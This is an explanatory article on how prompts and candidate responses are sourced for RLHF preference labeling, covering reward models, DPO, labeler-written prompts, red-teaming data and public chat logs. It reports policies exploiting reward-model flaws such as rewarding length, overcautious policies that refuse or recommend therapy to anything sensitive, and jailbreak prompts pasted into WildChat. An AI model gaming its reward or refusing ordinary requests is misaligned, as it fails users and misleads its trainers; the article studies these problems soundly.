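# Sourcing prompts and candidate responses for preference labeling

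## What a preference comparison contains and what it is used for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these judgments to give any response a score that predicts what people would prefer. The language model, called the policy in this setting, then learns to produce responses that score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on summarizing text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to the varied requests that customers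 sent to OpenAI. Most later work has followed the approach used to train the paper's models, called InstructGPT.

Comparisons are an indirect way to tell a model what to do. Developers use them because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because, as Lambert points out, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### From prompt to label

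A comparison consists of one prompt, two candidate responses and a label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

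Training uses only which response the labeler preferred, not why. The label does not record whether the labeler chose it for the correct name, the caution, or the fuller reply, and only other comparisons can settle which of these the reward model should credit. The label is also relative; Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. Labelers frequently use a finer scale, such as five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie, but developers usually reduce the answer to "A" or "B" before training.

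Labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, two labelers who each picked the better response with probability 0.84 would agree about that often, so a fair number of labels are wrong.

Before anyone can compare responses, a model has to write them, and a freshly pretrained model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer prompts by training it to imitate good responses written by labelers. Liu and colleagues list the limits of using supervised fine-tuning alone: ideal answers are expensive to write, the set of demonstrations stays fixed while preferences change, and qualities such as tone or safety seldom have one correct answer. In RLHF, the fine-tuned model typically writes the first candidate responses and is also the starting point for both the policy and the reward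 model.

Temperature controls how random a language model's output is. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the sampler divides the model's scores for the possible next tokens by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If only two tokens have a realistic chance and their scores differ by 1, the sampler picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature 0 it always picks the higher-scoring token, so two responses from the same model to the same prompt will normally be identical, and there is nothing to compare.

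An on-policy response comes from the current policy or a recent version of it. An off-policy response comes from anywhere else, such as an older checkpoint (a saved earlier state of the model), another developer's model or a person. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" more strictly means data from the very latest version of the policy, but Lambert notes that people who collect preferences also use it for data from the current family of models. Both answers about the South African president are off-policy for a team training its own model. The distinction might matter because models differ in how they phrase things and in the errors they tend to make, though Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented".

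The label can also come from a model judge, a language model that receives instructions, the prompt and both responses, and returns a verdict. Under one well-known set of instructions, which Lambert reprints, the judge must explain its reasoning, disregard the order and length of the answers, and then name A, B or a tie. Developers often run the judge at temperature 0 so that its verdicts vary less. Model judges are attractive because they cost less than human labelers, but developers can also use both. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early scheme in which a model supplied the labels for harmlessness and people supplied those for helpfulness.

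### From label to reward

Learning a score from labels takes an assumption about how the labels arise. Most reward models borrow the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a labeler prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

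P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each additional point of reward difference multiplies the odds in favor of A by e, or about 2.7.

Training fits the reward model to the labels by maximum likelihood. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label the labeler actually gave:

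loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

| Reward of A minus reward of B | Probability that the labeler prefers A | Loss if the labeler prefers A | Loss if the labeler prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

In the South African example, suppose that early in training the reward model gives the Zuma answer an invented score of 0.4 and the preferred Ramaphosa answer −0.6. The preferred answer trails by 1, so the model assigns a probability of 0.27 to the correct preference, and the loss is 1.31. The update pushes the Ramaphosa score up and the Zuma score down, with a strength proportional to the probability the model assigned to the wrong preference, here 0.73. If the Ramaphosa answer had already led by 3, that probability would have been 0.05 and the update would have changed the scores very little.

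The update affects more than the scores of these two answers. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts tokens, with a small one that outputs a single number. Every prompt and response passes through the same weights, so a step that raises the Ramaphosa answer's score also shifts the scores of other responses that resemble it in any way the model represents. A reward model needs this effect to score answers that labelers haven't judged, but the same effect can teach it to reward the wrong features.

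Teams vary the loss in small ways. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. When the team shuffled these comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because comparisons from the same ranking are so closely related. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together and averaging their losses fixed the overfitting. Meta's Llama 2 team accounted for the strength of each preference by subtracting a margin inside the sigmoid, which pushes the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two scores when the preference is strong. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing gains.

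### From reward to policy

In the classic method, training the policy is a loop. The system draws a prompt, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. What the loop maximizes, on average over prompts and responses, is

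r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which the policy started. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference, and β sets its weight. (Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.)

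Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from a known result about the objective above. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes it is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives

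r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopelessly expensive. But Z(x) is the same for both responses in a comparison, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference of their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is the reward model's loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred|x) / π₀(preferred|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)))

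Each step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, giving the most weight to comparisons that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

DPO takes less compute and is easier to run, and it uses the same data. However, Zhong and colleagues report that methods with an implicit reward, like DPO, are generally worse than explicit reward models at predicting preferences. DPO in its basic form also samples no responses during training. It learns only from the responses in the dataset, so a team that chooses them badly can't correct the problem during the training run.

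### Why the choice of data matters

The reward model learns from prompts and responses that labelers judged, and is then used to score others. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored every response the policy wrote to those prompts, whether or not a labeler had seen anything like it. The team also tested how well its reward models generalized to new labelers. They predicted the preferences of labelers in their training set 72.4% of the time, and those of held-out labelers 69.6% of the time. This small drop suggests that the reward models did not depend heavily on whose labels the team used, but it is much weaker evidence of how well they score responses unlike those in the dataset. Zhong and colleagues identify poor generalization to such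 unfamiliar inputs as a main source of problems when reward models are used to train policies.

Policy training makes the difficulty worse because it optimizes for high scores, however they are obtained. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model without getting better at what people wanted. The answer that won the South African comparison was correct, but it was also longer and more hedged. If correct answers in a dataset are nearly always the longer ones, a reward model can fit its labels well by rewarding length. The mistake may hardly show among responses of ordinary length, but a policy in training can then make its answers much longer than anything the labelers read, and the score keeps rising. The penalty for drift limits this, and Rafailov and colleagues say one of its purposes is to keep the policy near the responses on which the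 reward model is accurate. However, the penalty also limits useful changes. A few pairs of equal length in which one answer named the wrong president would have been a better remedy for this error.

Collecting more labels does not expose a fault that both candidate responses share to the same degree. The formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, and the shared fault cancels out. For example, if every candidate response to a medical question omits the same warning, the reward model cannot learn from labels on those candidates that the warning is missing. At least one candidate has to include the warning for the model to learn this.

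A team that collects comparisons first decides whether to get its prompts from labelers, the logs of real users, or a filtered mixture. It then decides how to sample candidate responses, whether to take them from the model in training or from other models, and whether to collect everything at once or in repeated rounds as the model in training changes. Finally, because it can nearly always generate more pairs than it can label, it decides which pairs to send to the labelers.

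## Having labelers write the prompts

If a team's model has no users yet, there are no messages to log, so the team pays people to write prompts. Prompts from labelers remain useful after launch, because users may rarely ask for a skill the team wants the model to have, and few try to trick the model into giving dangerous advice, as safety testing requires. Some companies also keep their customers' messages out of training. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) state in *Llama 2* that the supervised fine-tuning data for Meta's chat model included no Meta user data.

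Writing prompts is difficult for labelers because they have to imagine needs they don't have, whereas someone who wants to cancel a phone contract already knows what to ask. A labeler on the two-hundredth prompt of the week may fall back on the same few topics.

### Starting without suitable users

When OpenAI began the InstructGPT project, its customers were using GPT-3, which continued text, so they wrote openings for it to continue instead of the instructions the project needed. In one schematic example from Ouyang and colleagues, a person looking for a boy's name types a heading and a numbered list with two names filled in and the third left blank. With a model that follows instructions, the same person could ask for names. OpenAI needed such requests to train that model, but couldn't collect them from customers until the model existed. Labelers therefore wrote the first ones, which were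 of three kinds.

For plain prompts, labelers made up any task they liked, provided that the tasks were diverse.

For few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples before the question, labelers wrote an instruction and several pairs of queries and responses. The instruction might be to give the sentiment of a tweet, with tweets as the queries and "Positive" or "Negative" as the responses. The team made K training examples from K pairs by using each pair once as the question and the other K − 1 as the worked examples. Five tweets with their answers thus produced five training examples, each with four solved tweets and one to solve. This saves labor, but the five examples share an instruction and nearly all of their text, so they add much less variety than five plain prompts would.

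For user-based prompts, labelers worked from the uses that people had described when they joined the waitlist for OpenAI's API, the service through which developers send prompts to its models. To protect the applicants, a separate labeler first turned the applications into vague, high-level tasks and removed anything specific to an applicant. In a hypothetical case, a firm's plan to turn its inspectors' notes into letters to tenants might have become the task "rewrite notes as formal letters". Other labelers then wrote prompts for the tasks.

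Only the user-based prompts drew on evidence of what customers wanted, and that evidence was limited. Applicants described what they hoped to do before they had tried it, and anonymizing the applications removed the details that often make a real request hard. Even so, the applications probably included uses that labelers would not have thought of on their own. Ouyang and colleagues trained on all three kinds of prompts together, so their results can't show which kind was most useful.

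OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on these prompts, with answers that labelers also wrote, and released it as a beta in early 2021. Customers supplied most of the prompts from then on, but labelers' prompts still made up a noticeable part of the reward model's data. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what five companies had published about how they align six families of models, Chalkidis (2025) counts comparisons on about 10,000 prompts from labelers and 41,000 from customers. (The total exceeds the 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model, presumably because it includes prompts kept for validation.) During reinforcement learning, OpenAI trained the policy only on customers' prompts.

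### Writing prompts during a conversation

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected prompts in live chats. A labeler typed a message and saw two candidate responses, which came from the same model or from two different ones. The labeler chose the more helpful and honest response, then continued the conversation from it by writing the next message. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Labelers could ask for help with any text-only task. The team largely left them to decide what counted as helpful, and hoped that variety would make up for the lack of intensive checking.

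A live chat with a model produces follow-up messages that labelers would have to invent if they wrote prompts in isolation. If the model misunderstands a request, the labeler can correct it as a real user would, and the correction becomes part of the next prompt. However, every message after the first depends on which model the labeler is talking to. Labelers who talk to a weak model may spend many turns correcting misunderstandings that a stronger model would have avoided.

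Touvron and colleagues had a related problem when they collected conversations for comparing Llama 2-Chat with other chat models. If all the conversations had come from chats with one model, the test might have favored that model, so they asked labelers to use four methods: talking to ChatGPT, talking to Llama 2-Chat, alternating between the two, and picking the better of the two models' responses at every turn. A team collecting training prompts could do the same, although some conversations would then contain earlier turns that its own model would not have written.

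### Writing prompts to provoke harm

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. For their second dataset, Bai and colleagues asked labelers to get harmful responses from the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery or provoking it into abuse. At each turn, the labelers chose the more harmful of two responses, which then continued the conversation. The researchers warned the labelers that they might see upsetting content and frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

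The team later advised others against this rule because of its effect on later turns. Suppose a labeler asks for a plan to rob a bank, and one candidate refuses while the other begins to plan. The labeler picks the plan, so the next prompt includes an assistant already helping with the robbery, and both new candidates may well continue to help. After the first turn, the reward model is therefore trained mostly on comparisons between bad responses and worse ones. The labels themselves were usable, since a labeler who picks the more harmful response also identifies the less harmful one, and a reward model can learn from that.

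Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. Their data contained little that could teach a model this skill. A short refusal was enough to score very well on red-teaming prompts, and refusing was easier to learn than being helpful. Earlier in the project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

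The team's measurements fit this explanation. On red-teaming prompts not seen in training, the policy's responses scored near the top of the range found in the harmlessness comparisons, where the reward model had few examples, while its helpfulness scores were well within the range of the data. The team partly corrected the imbalance by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. For future work, it recommended that labelers mainly choose the response that takes the conversation in a better direction.

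That recommendation can confuse labelers. In early versions of the task, Bai and colleagues asked labelers to provoke harmful responses and then pick the less harmful one. This confused some labelers, which often led to errors in the data. Having labelers pick the more harmful response also suited the team's aim of learning how far people could push its models.

Both problems arise because a single click labels the pair and decides how the conversation continues. An interface could instead let the labeler mark the better response and then separately choose which one to continue from. This might reduce the confusion, but the team would still have to continue some conversations from the better response, or the later turns would be as lopsided as before.

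Touvron and colleagues also had labelers write adversarial prompts for safety, and they recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the comparisons, only the preferred response was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%. The team left out any comparison in which the labeler preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

So fewer than one in five comparisons directly contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one. Pairs of unsafe responses can't, on their own, teach a reward model that a safe answer would have been better. Pairs of safe responses are still useful, because a reward model can learn from them to tell a thoughtful refusal from a curt one. Helpfulness data seems to help with this. Touvron and colleagues included 10% helpfulness comparisons in the safety reward model's training mixture and found them especially beneficial for accuracy on pairs in which both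 responses were safe.

### Moving from simple prompts to hard ones

For Llama 2, labelers wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses. The team also planned how difficult the prompts should be, asking for relatively simple ones while the first model was in use and later for more complex ones that would teach the model new skills.

This order makes sense if a comparison is most informative when the two responses differ in quality. If a weak model fails a hard task twice, or a strong model does an easy task well twice, the labeler has little basis for preferring one response. Raising the difficulty as the model improves should keep more of the prompts at a level where it succeeds only some of the time.

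In an appendix, Touvron and colleagues offer evidence that the prompts did become harder. For each new batch of prompts, they sampled responses from models trained on the batches, scored them with a reward model, and plotted the maximum and median scores. Both fell from batch to batch. Even the best of several responses scored worse, so the decline was not simply due to more unlucky samples. The models were also improving, so scores should have risen if the prompts had stayed equally difficult.

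However, the loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so a lower score on a new batch might reflect a change of subject rather than a harder task. Touvron and colleagues asked people to rate responses to a set of test prompts from 1 to 7, with three reviews for each, and found that the reward model's scores agreed well with the ratings overall. This makes it more plausible that scores can be compared across prompts, but it doesn't rule out a shift in scores between batches.

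The prompts did not become much longer, averaging 25 tokens in the first batch and 32 in the last, with a peak of 47 in between. Most of any added difficulty must therefore have come from what labelers asked for or from the conversation before it. The team concluded only that the falling scores suggest harder prompts. To find out whether the curriculum also produced a better model, the team would have needed a second group of labelers who wrote prompts of mixed difficulty from the start.

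### When a few people write most of the data

At one stage, about 20 labelers had produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's data. Even a dataset with tens of thousands of comparisons can reflect the interests of a small group.

How a team pays its labelers can add to this concentration. Anthropic hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pays by the task, and on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations with hourly pay, but the MTurk labelers worked much faster. The regular team eventually had about 30 people, roughly half from each platform, but the MTurk half usually made 80 to 85% of the team's weekly comparisons.

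A small team can also leave out whole groups of people. Of the 28 regular labelers who answered a survey, none was 55 or older, compared with 18 of 115 in Anthropic's wider pool. Asking the same 28 people for more varied prompts would do little to fill that gap.

Repetition is the most visible problem when labelers write the prompts, and Anthropic generally told its labelers not to repeat themselves. Bai and colleagues suspect that this led labelers who had done the task many times to drift toward more esoteric conversations. Real users ask for the same things over and over. If every labeler asks for help with a cover letter once and then moves on to something stranger, the dataset will have too few cover letter requests and too many odd ones. Banning near-identical prompts would do less damage than demanding novelty in general.

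The usual checks on labelers are poor at detecting any of this. Teams commonly give all labelers some of the same pairs and measure how often they agree with one another or with answers prepared by researchers. Bai and colleagues tried having labelers review each other's conversations. Agreement between author and reviewer was a bad guide to the quality of a conversation, because labelers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A team that dismissed people for low agreement could lose its best writers. Anthropic also considered judging labelers by how well they reviewed other people's work, but the results were a poor match for its own impressions of their writing.

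In the end the team relied on spot checks. Researchers read some of the conversations of the most prolific labelers, judged how sophisticated and varied they were, and kept a list of people to go on working with. This takes little time when 20 people write 80% of the data. The team also guessed that people who wrote well would judge responses well, but later found that its researchers and the labelers agreed only about 63% of the time. Spot checks also depend on what researchers find interesting, so a labeler who wrote plain, dull requests like those of ordinary users might not have impressed them.

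Lists of tasks are a more direct remedy for narrow topics. Partway through the project, Anthropic sent its regular labelers suggestions such as these:

- Paste in a long document and ask for a summary or for quotations on one issue.
- Ask for a piece of writing one paragraph at a time, or for very specific edits.
- Ask for help with something that looks bad but isn't, such as making an angry email full of swear words friendly.
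- Ask why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, and see whether the model objects.

The third suggestion addresses the exaggerated caution described above, since a reward model trained only on harmful and ordinary requests can learn to penalize any answer to a request containing alarming words. The pasta question tests whether the model will contradict a user. Users might rarely send either kind of prompt, so a team that wants the model to handle them has good reason to have labelers write them.

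A quota is stricter than a list of suggestions because it fixes how many prompts each category should contain. For their tests of helpfulness, Touvron and colleagues collected prompts in five categories: factual questions, writing and content creation, language assistance, recommendations, and dialogue. A team could set a number for each category and also limit how many prompts each labeler writes. Quotas can't ensure that the prompts within a category resemble what people really ask, and hurried labelers may fill the last places with anything that fits.

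Teams should also compare annotation suppliers before placing a large order. Touvron and colleagues found that annotations from different platforms and vendors led to markedly different performance in the trained model. Those annotations were supervised fine-tuning data, for which labelers wrote both the prompts and the answers, so the prompts may explain only part of the difference.

A language model can generate many more prompts from a small set of human-written ones. Bai and colleagues showed a large language model about ten good human queries at a time and had it write more. They combined 369,000 prompts generated this way with 137,000 from their labelers' conversations. The policy learned about as efficiently from the generated prompts as from the human ones. But the team used the generated prompts for reinforcement learning, which needs no new labels, so the result doesn't show that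 such prompts produce good comparisons for labeling. A model that imitates the queries of a few labelers will probably also copy their interests.

### What written prompts cost

When labelers write the prompts, a team pays for writing as well as judging, whereas with logged prompts it pays mostly for judging. How it should divide its budget depends on which of the two is more expensive. Suppose, with made-up prices, that writing a prompt costs $3 and that reading and judging each response costs $0.50. A prompt with two responses then costs $4, so $100 buys 25 prompts and 25 comparisons. A prompt with four responses to rank costs $5, so $100 buys 20 prompts and 120 comparisons. The team gets five fewer prompts but 95 more comparisons, although comparisons from the same ranking provide much of the same information.

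If writing a prompt costs only $0.50 and judging costs $1 per response, the same budget buys 40 prompts with two responses each or 22 with four, and the loss of variety is much greater. Touvron and colleagues chose pairs over other schemes mainly to make the prompts as diverse as possible. By this arithmetic, that reason for using pairs is strongest when prompts are cheap to write.

Hard prompts make both writing and judging more expensive. A labeler needs some knowledge of medicine or law to write a demanding question about it, and at least as much to judge the answers. Even with general labelers, Bai and colleagues noticed that choosing between responses became harder as the conversations grew more sophisticated. They tried to pay everyone significantly above California's minimum wage and raised the rate for slower tasks. Specialists would presumably expect much more.

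Developers now disclose little about how they source prompts. Chalkidis found no information on how OpenAI selected prompts for GPT-4 and its successors, or on how Anthropic did so after its 2022 work. For Gemini 1.5, Google wrote only that it sourced prompts to cover its safety policies and use cases. Anthropic has since disclosed that it hires through several data-work platforms, whose workers choose between model outputs and test models adversarially. Chalkidis objects that this lack of disclosure obscures the labor behind the models. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the prompts now come from paid experts, or what developers pay for them.

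## Taking prompts from logged user conversations

Once a model has users, they write prompts for free about things they actually want done. But they don't write with training in mind. They paste in their own medical results, send the same template hundreds of times, and mostly ask for things they think the model can do.

### How OpenAI selected its customers' prompts

For InstructGPT, OpenAI took prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers could type directly to its models. Customers had sent most of these prompts to the beta version of InstructGPT. Whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI showed them an alert that it could use their prompts to train future versions.

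OpenAI did not use production traffic, the requests that customers' own products send through the API. Ouyang and colleagues explain that informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. If a travel company builds a booking assistant on the API, for example, the messages come from travelers who never open the Playground and would not see an alert there. The drawback is that Playground prompts come from customers who may only be trying things out. For a while the team had labelers mark potentially harmful outputs. It stopped because labelers had to speculate about how people would eventually use the outputs, which was especially hard with Playground prompts.

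To remove duplicates, the team looked for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text. Developers often write a fixed instruction and change only what follows it. A customer who tests a sentiment classifier on 500 tweets produces 500 nearly identical prompts, and without this check labelers might judge the same task repeatedly. The check misses templates in which the changing text comes first. One of the team's sample prompts is a news article followed by "Tl;dr:", and prompts of this kind would each begin differently.

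A cap of 200 prompts per user (roughly 200 per organization, according to the paper's appendix) limits the effect of any duplicates that the duplicate check misses. The reward model's training set had 26,584 customer prompts, so one user could supply at most 0.8% of them. Few can have come near the cap, because customers in this set averaged 5.35 prompts each. That implies about 5,000 customers, far more than the roughly 20 labelers who at one stage had written most of Anthropic's data.

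The team also put all of each customer's prompts into a single split (training, validation or test). A random split could have put prompts built from the same customer's template in both training and test data, and the test results would then have overstated how well the model did for new customers. The splits still differed in makeup. Customers in the reward model's validation set averaged 28 prompts each, so its 14,399 customer prompts came from about 500 customers.

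Finally, the team filtered the training prompts for personal information so that the models would not learn sensitive details about customers. But a filter that drops whole prompts also drops the tasks that need such details. Another sample prompt asks the model to turn a résumé into a profile overview. Real résumés contain names and phone numbers, so a strict filter would leave very few of them. A team that wants its model to handle résumés can have labelers write some for invented people.

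After these steps, OpenAI had the following numbers of prompts:

| Dataset | Labelers, training | Customers, training | Labelers, validation | Customers, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 1,550 | 103 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 3,488 | 14,399 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 0 | 16,185 |

Customers supplied 80% of the reward model's training prompts but only 11% of those for supervised fine-tuning.

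### What the customers wanted

Labelers sorted the customers' prompts into ten uses. Generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6% of the prompts. Open question answering, in which the model must rely on its own knowledge, made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, and rewriting 6.6%. Summarization made up 4.2%, classification 3.5%, and questions about a supplied text 2.6%.

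The public datasets of the time did not reflect this mix. Ouyang and colleagues note that they favored tasks a program can score, such as classification and question answering, which together made up about 18% of customers' requests. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples. On customers' prompts, both models did slightly worse than the supervised InstructGPT model, which was trained on about 13,000 examples. The answers in the two collections were also written differently from those in InstructGPT's training data, so the mix of tasks may not fully explain the result.

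Customers also seem to have raised sensitive subjects more often than labelers did. Labelers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, compared with 0.9% of the mostly labeler-written prompts for supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the team changed its categories during the project and labelers did not mark every prompt for every category.

The log had few prompts in languages other than English. An automatic classifier identified 96% of the whole dataset as English, and the team thought the true share might be 99% or more.

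### Conversations that people chose to share

Teams without a product of their own can use conversations that users of other products have made public, such as those that ChatGPT users voluntarily posted on the website ShareGPT. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues describe an NVIDIA preference dataset that took over 95% of its 10,681 prompts from ShareGPT.

NVIDIA kept the users' messages but discarded ChatGPT's answers, because developers' terms often forbid training a competing model on their models' outputs. For the conversations with several turns, about 29% of the dataset, an in-house model wrote replacements for the missing answers between the users' messages.

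The new answers may not fit what the user typed next. Suppose ChatGPT wrote a recipe with meat and the user replied, "I said vegetarian." If the in-house model's recipe is vegetarian, the user's complaint no longer makes sense. Wang and colleagues found that responses were very slightly less helpful when the prompt had more turns (a correlation of −0.05), and suggested that the models were worse at follow-ups, but mismatched turns could be another reason.

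HelpSteer2 also filtered prompts to suit its labelers, who were all in the United States. The team did not expect them to judge other languages or code, so it removed prompts involving either. It then added a small number of proprietary prompts for summarization, extraction and questions about a supplied text, because businesses need these tasks and the team thought ShareGPT was unlikely to contain many examples.

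To choose among the remaining prompts, the team grouped them into about 1,000 topics and sampled equally from each. A language model also rated each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5, and the team sampled equally from every level except the highest, which got double weight. Rare topics and demanding requests therefore make up a larger share of the dataset than they would in a random sample. But the dataset no longer reflects how often people ask for each thing, which was one reason to use a log.

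For the next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired labelers who could judge the code and non-English conversations that HelpSteer2 had excluded. They used ShareGPT prompts for 8,857 code comparisons, which programmers judged, and 8,063 comparisons in languages other than English, which fluent speakers judged. They took general and scientific prompts from WildChat, a newer and larger collection, to avoid reusing HelpSteer2's prompts. They also used software and manual checks to filter out unsafe content and personal information.

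### Logs from free chatbots

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected conversations for *WildChat* by paying for other people's use of ChatGPT. They put two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demonstrations. Users didn't need an account but had to agree to share their data. The public dataset has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to the end of April 2024.

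LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size and comes from a website that offered free access to 25 models between April and August 2023. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes most of the site's users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Visitors could talk to one model or compare two. Nearly half of the conversations involve Vicuna-13B, an open model, but this matters little to a team that wants only the prompts, because it can generate new responses.

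Zhao and colleagues compared these collections with ShareGPT:

| | ShareGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 94,145 | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Average turns per conversation | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average length of a user's message, in tokens | 94 | 70 | 296 |
| English share of turns | 92% | 78% | 53% |
| User messages flagged as toxic | 0.16% | 3.08% | 6.05% |

The bottom row probably reflects how each team recruited its users as much as what people want from a chatbot. People who post to ShareGPT choose which conversations to share, and few will choose embarrassing ones. WildChat's users were anonymous, which Zhao and colleagues think may have attracted people who avoid sites that require registration. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the flagged messages.

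The language shares also need some caution. Zhao and colleagues counted only 0.19% of ShareGPT's turns as Chinese, or roughly 600 turns, but HelpSteer3 found about 2,400 Chinese prompts there. The teams may have used different copies of ShareGPT or different language detection methods, so anyone who plans to rely on ShareGPT for a particular language should first count the prompts in that language.

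WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M also differ in topic, although both come from free chatbots offered to people who follow AI. A team that trained on only one log would get a very different idea of what users want than a team that used the other. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, 61.9% asked for help with writing and 6.7% for help with code. Zhao and colleagues had suspected that their technical audience would ask many coding questions, since people found the chatbots through Hugging Face and links on Reddit. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, most questions were about coding and software. The teams classified topics differently, but *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring both logs, also describes more creative writing in WildChat. It shows a cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

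Many LMSYS visitors were only testing the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. Zheng and colleagues warn that the log may also contain questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, two standard tests of language models. Training on these questions could raise a model's test scores without making it more useful, so a team should remove them before labeling.

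Both logs contain a lot of repetition. Zheng and colleagues sorted a sample of prompts into 20 clusters and found that two were full of messages built on the same template. People may have submitted these messages with scripts. They kept duplicates in the dataset to show what the site had really received. In WildChat, many users pasted in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) copied from the internet. The most common one, "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times and came from only 211 users.

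OpenAI's cap of 200 prompts per user would remove few of the Narotica prompts, because the users who sent them averaged about 18 copies each. Its duplicate check would probably catch nearly all of them, because the jailbreak starts with several paragraphs of fixed instructions and ends with the user's own request. The cap could be more useful than the duplicate check for clusters of scripted messages from a few busy users.

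Newer data is not always cleaner. An extended version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations and users toward the end. To avoid most of this non-conversational activity, the study used only conversations from before September 2024. In another cleaning step, it removed 3,099 users, identified by IP address, along with their 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 each.

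### Prompts that come with a vote

A visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Every vote for A or B is therefore a complete comparison, made without a paid labeler. The voter also knows what they meant by the prompt, which a hired labeler sometimes has to guess.

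In return, a team gives up control over the responses. The platform decides which models answer, so nearly all the responses are off-policy for any particular developer. Voters get no training and may not check facts. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that the questions were diverse and that votes agreed well with expert raters' votes. This is encouraging, although they ran the platform themselves, and agreement on average doesn't rule out poor votes on specialist questions.

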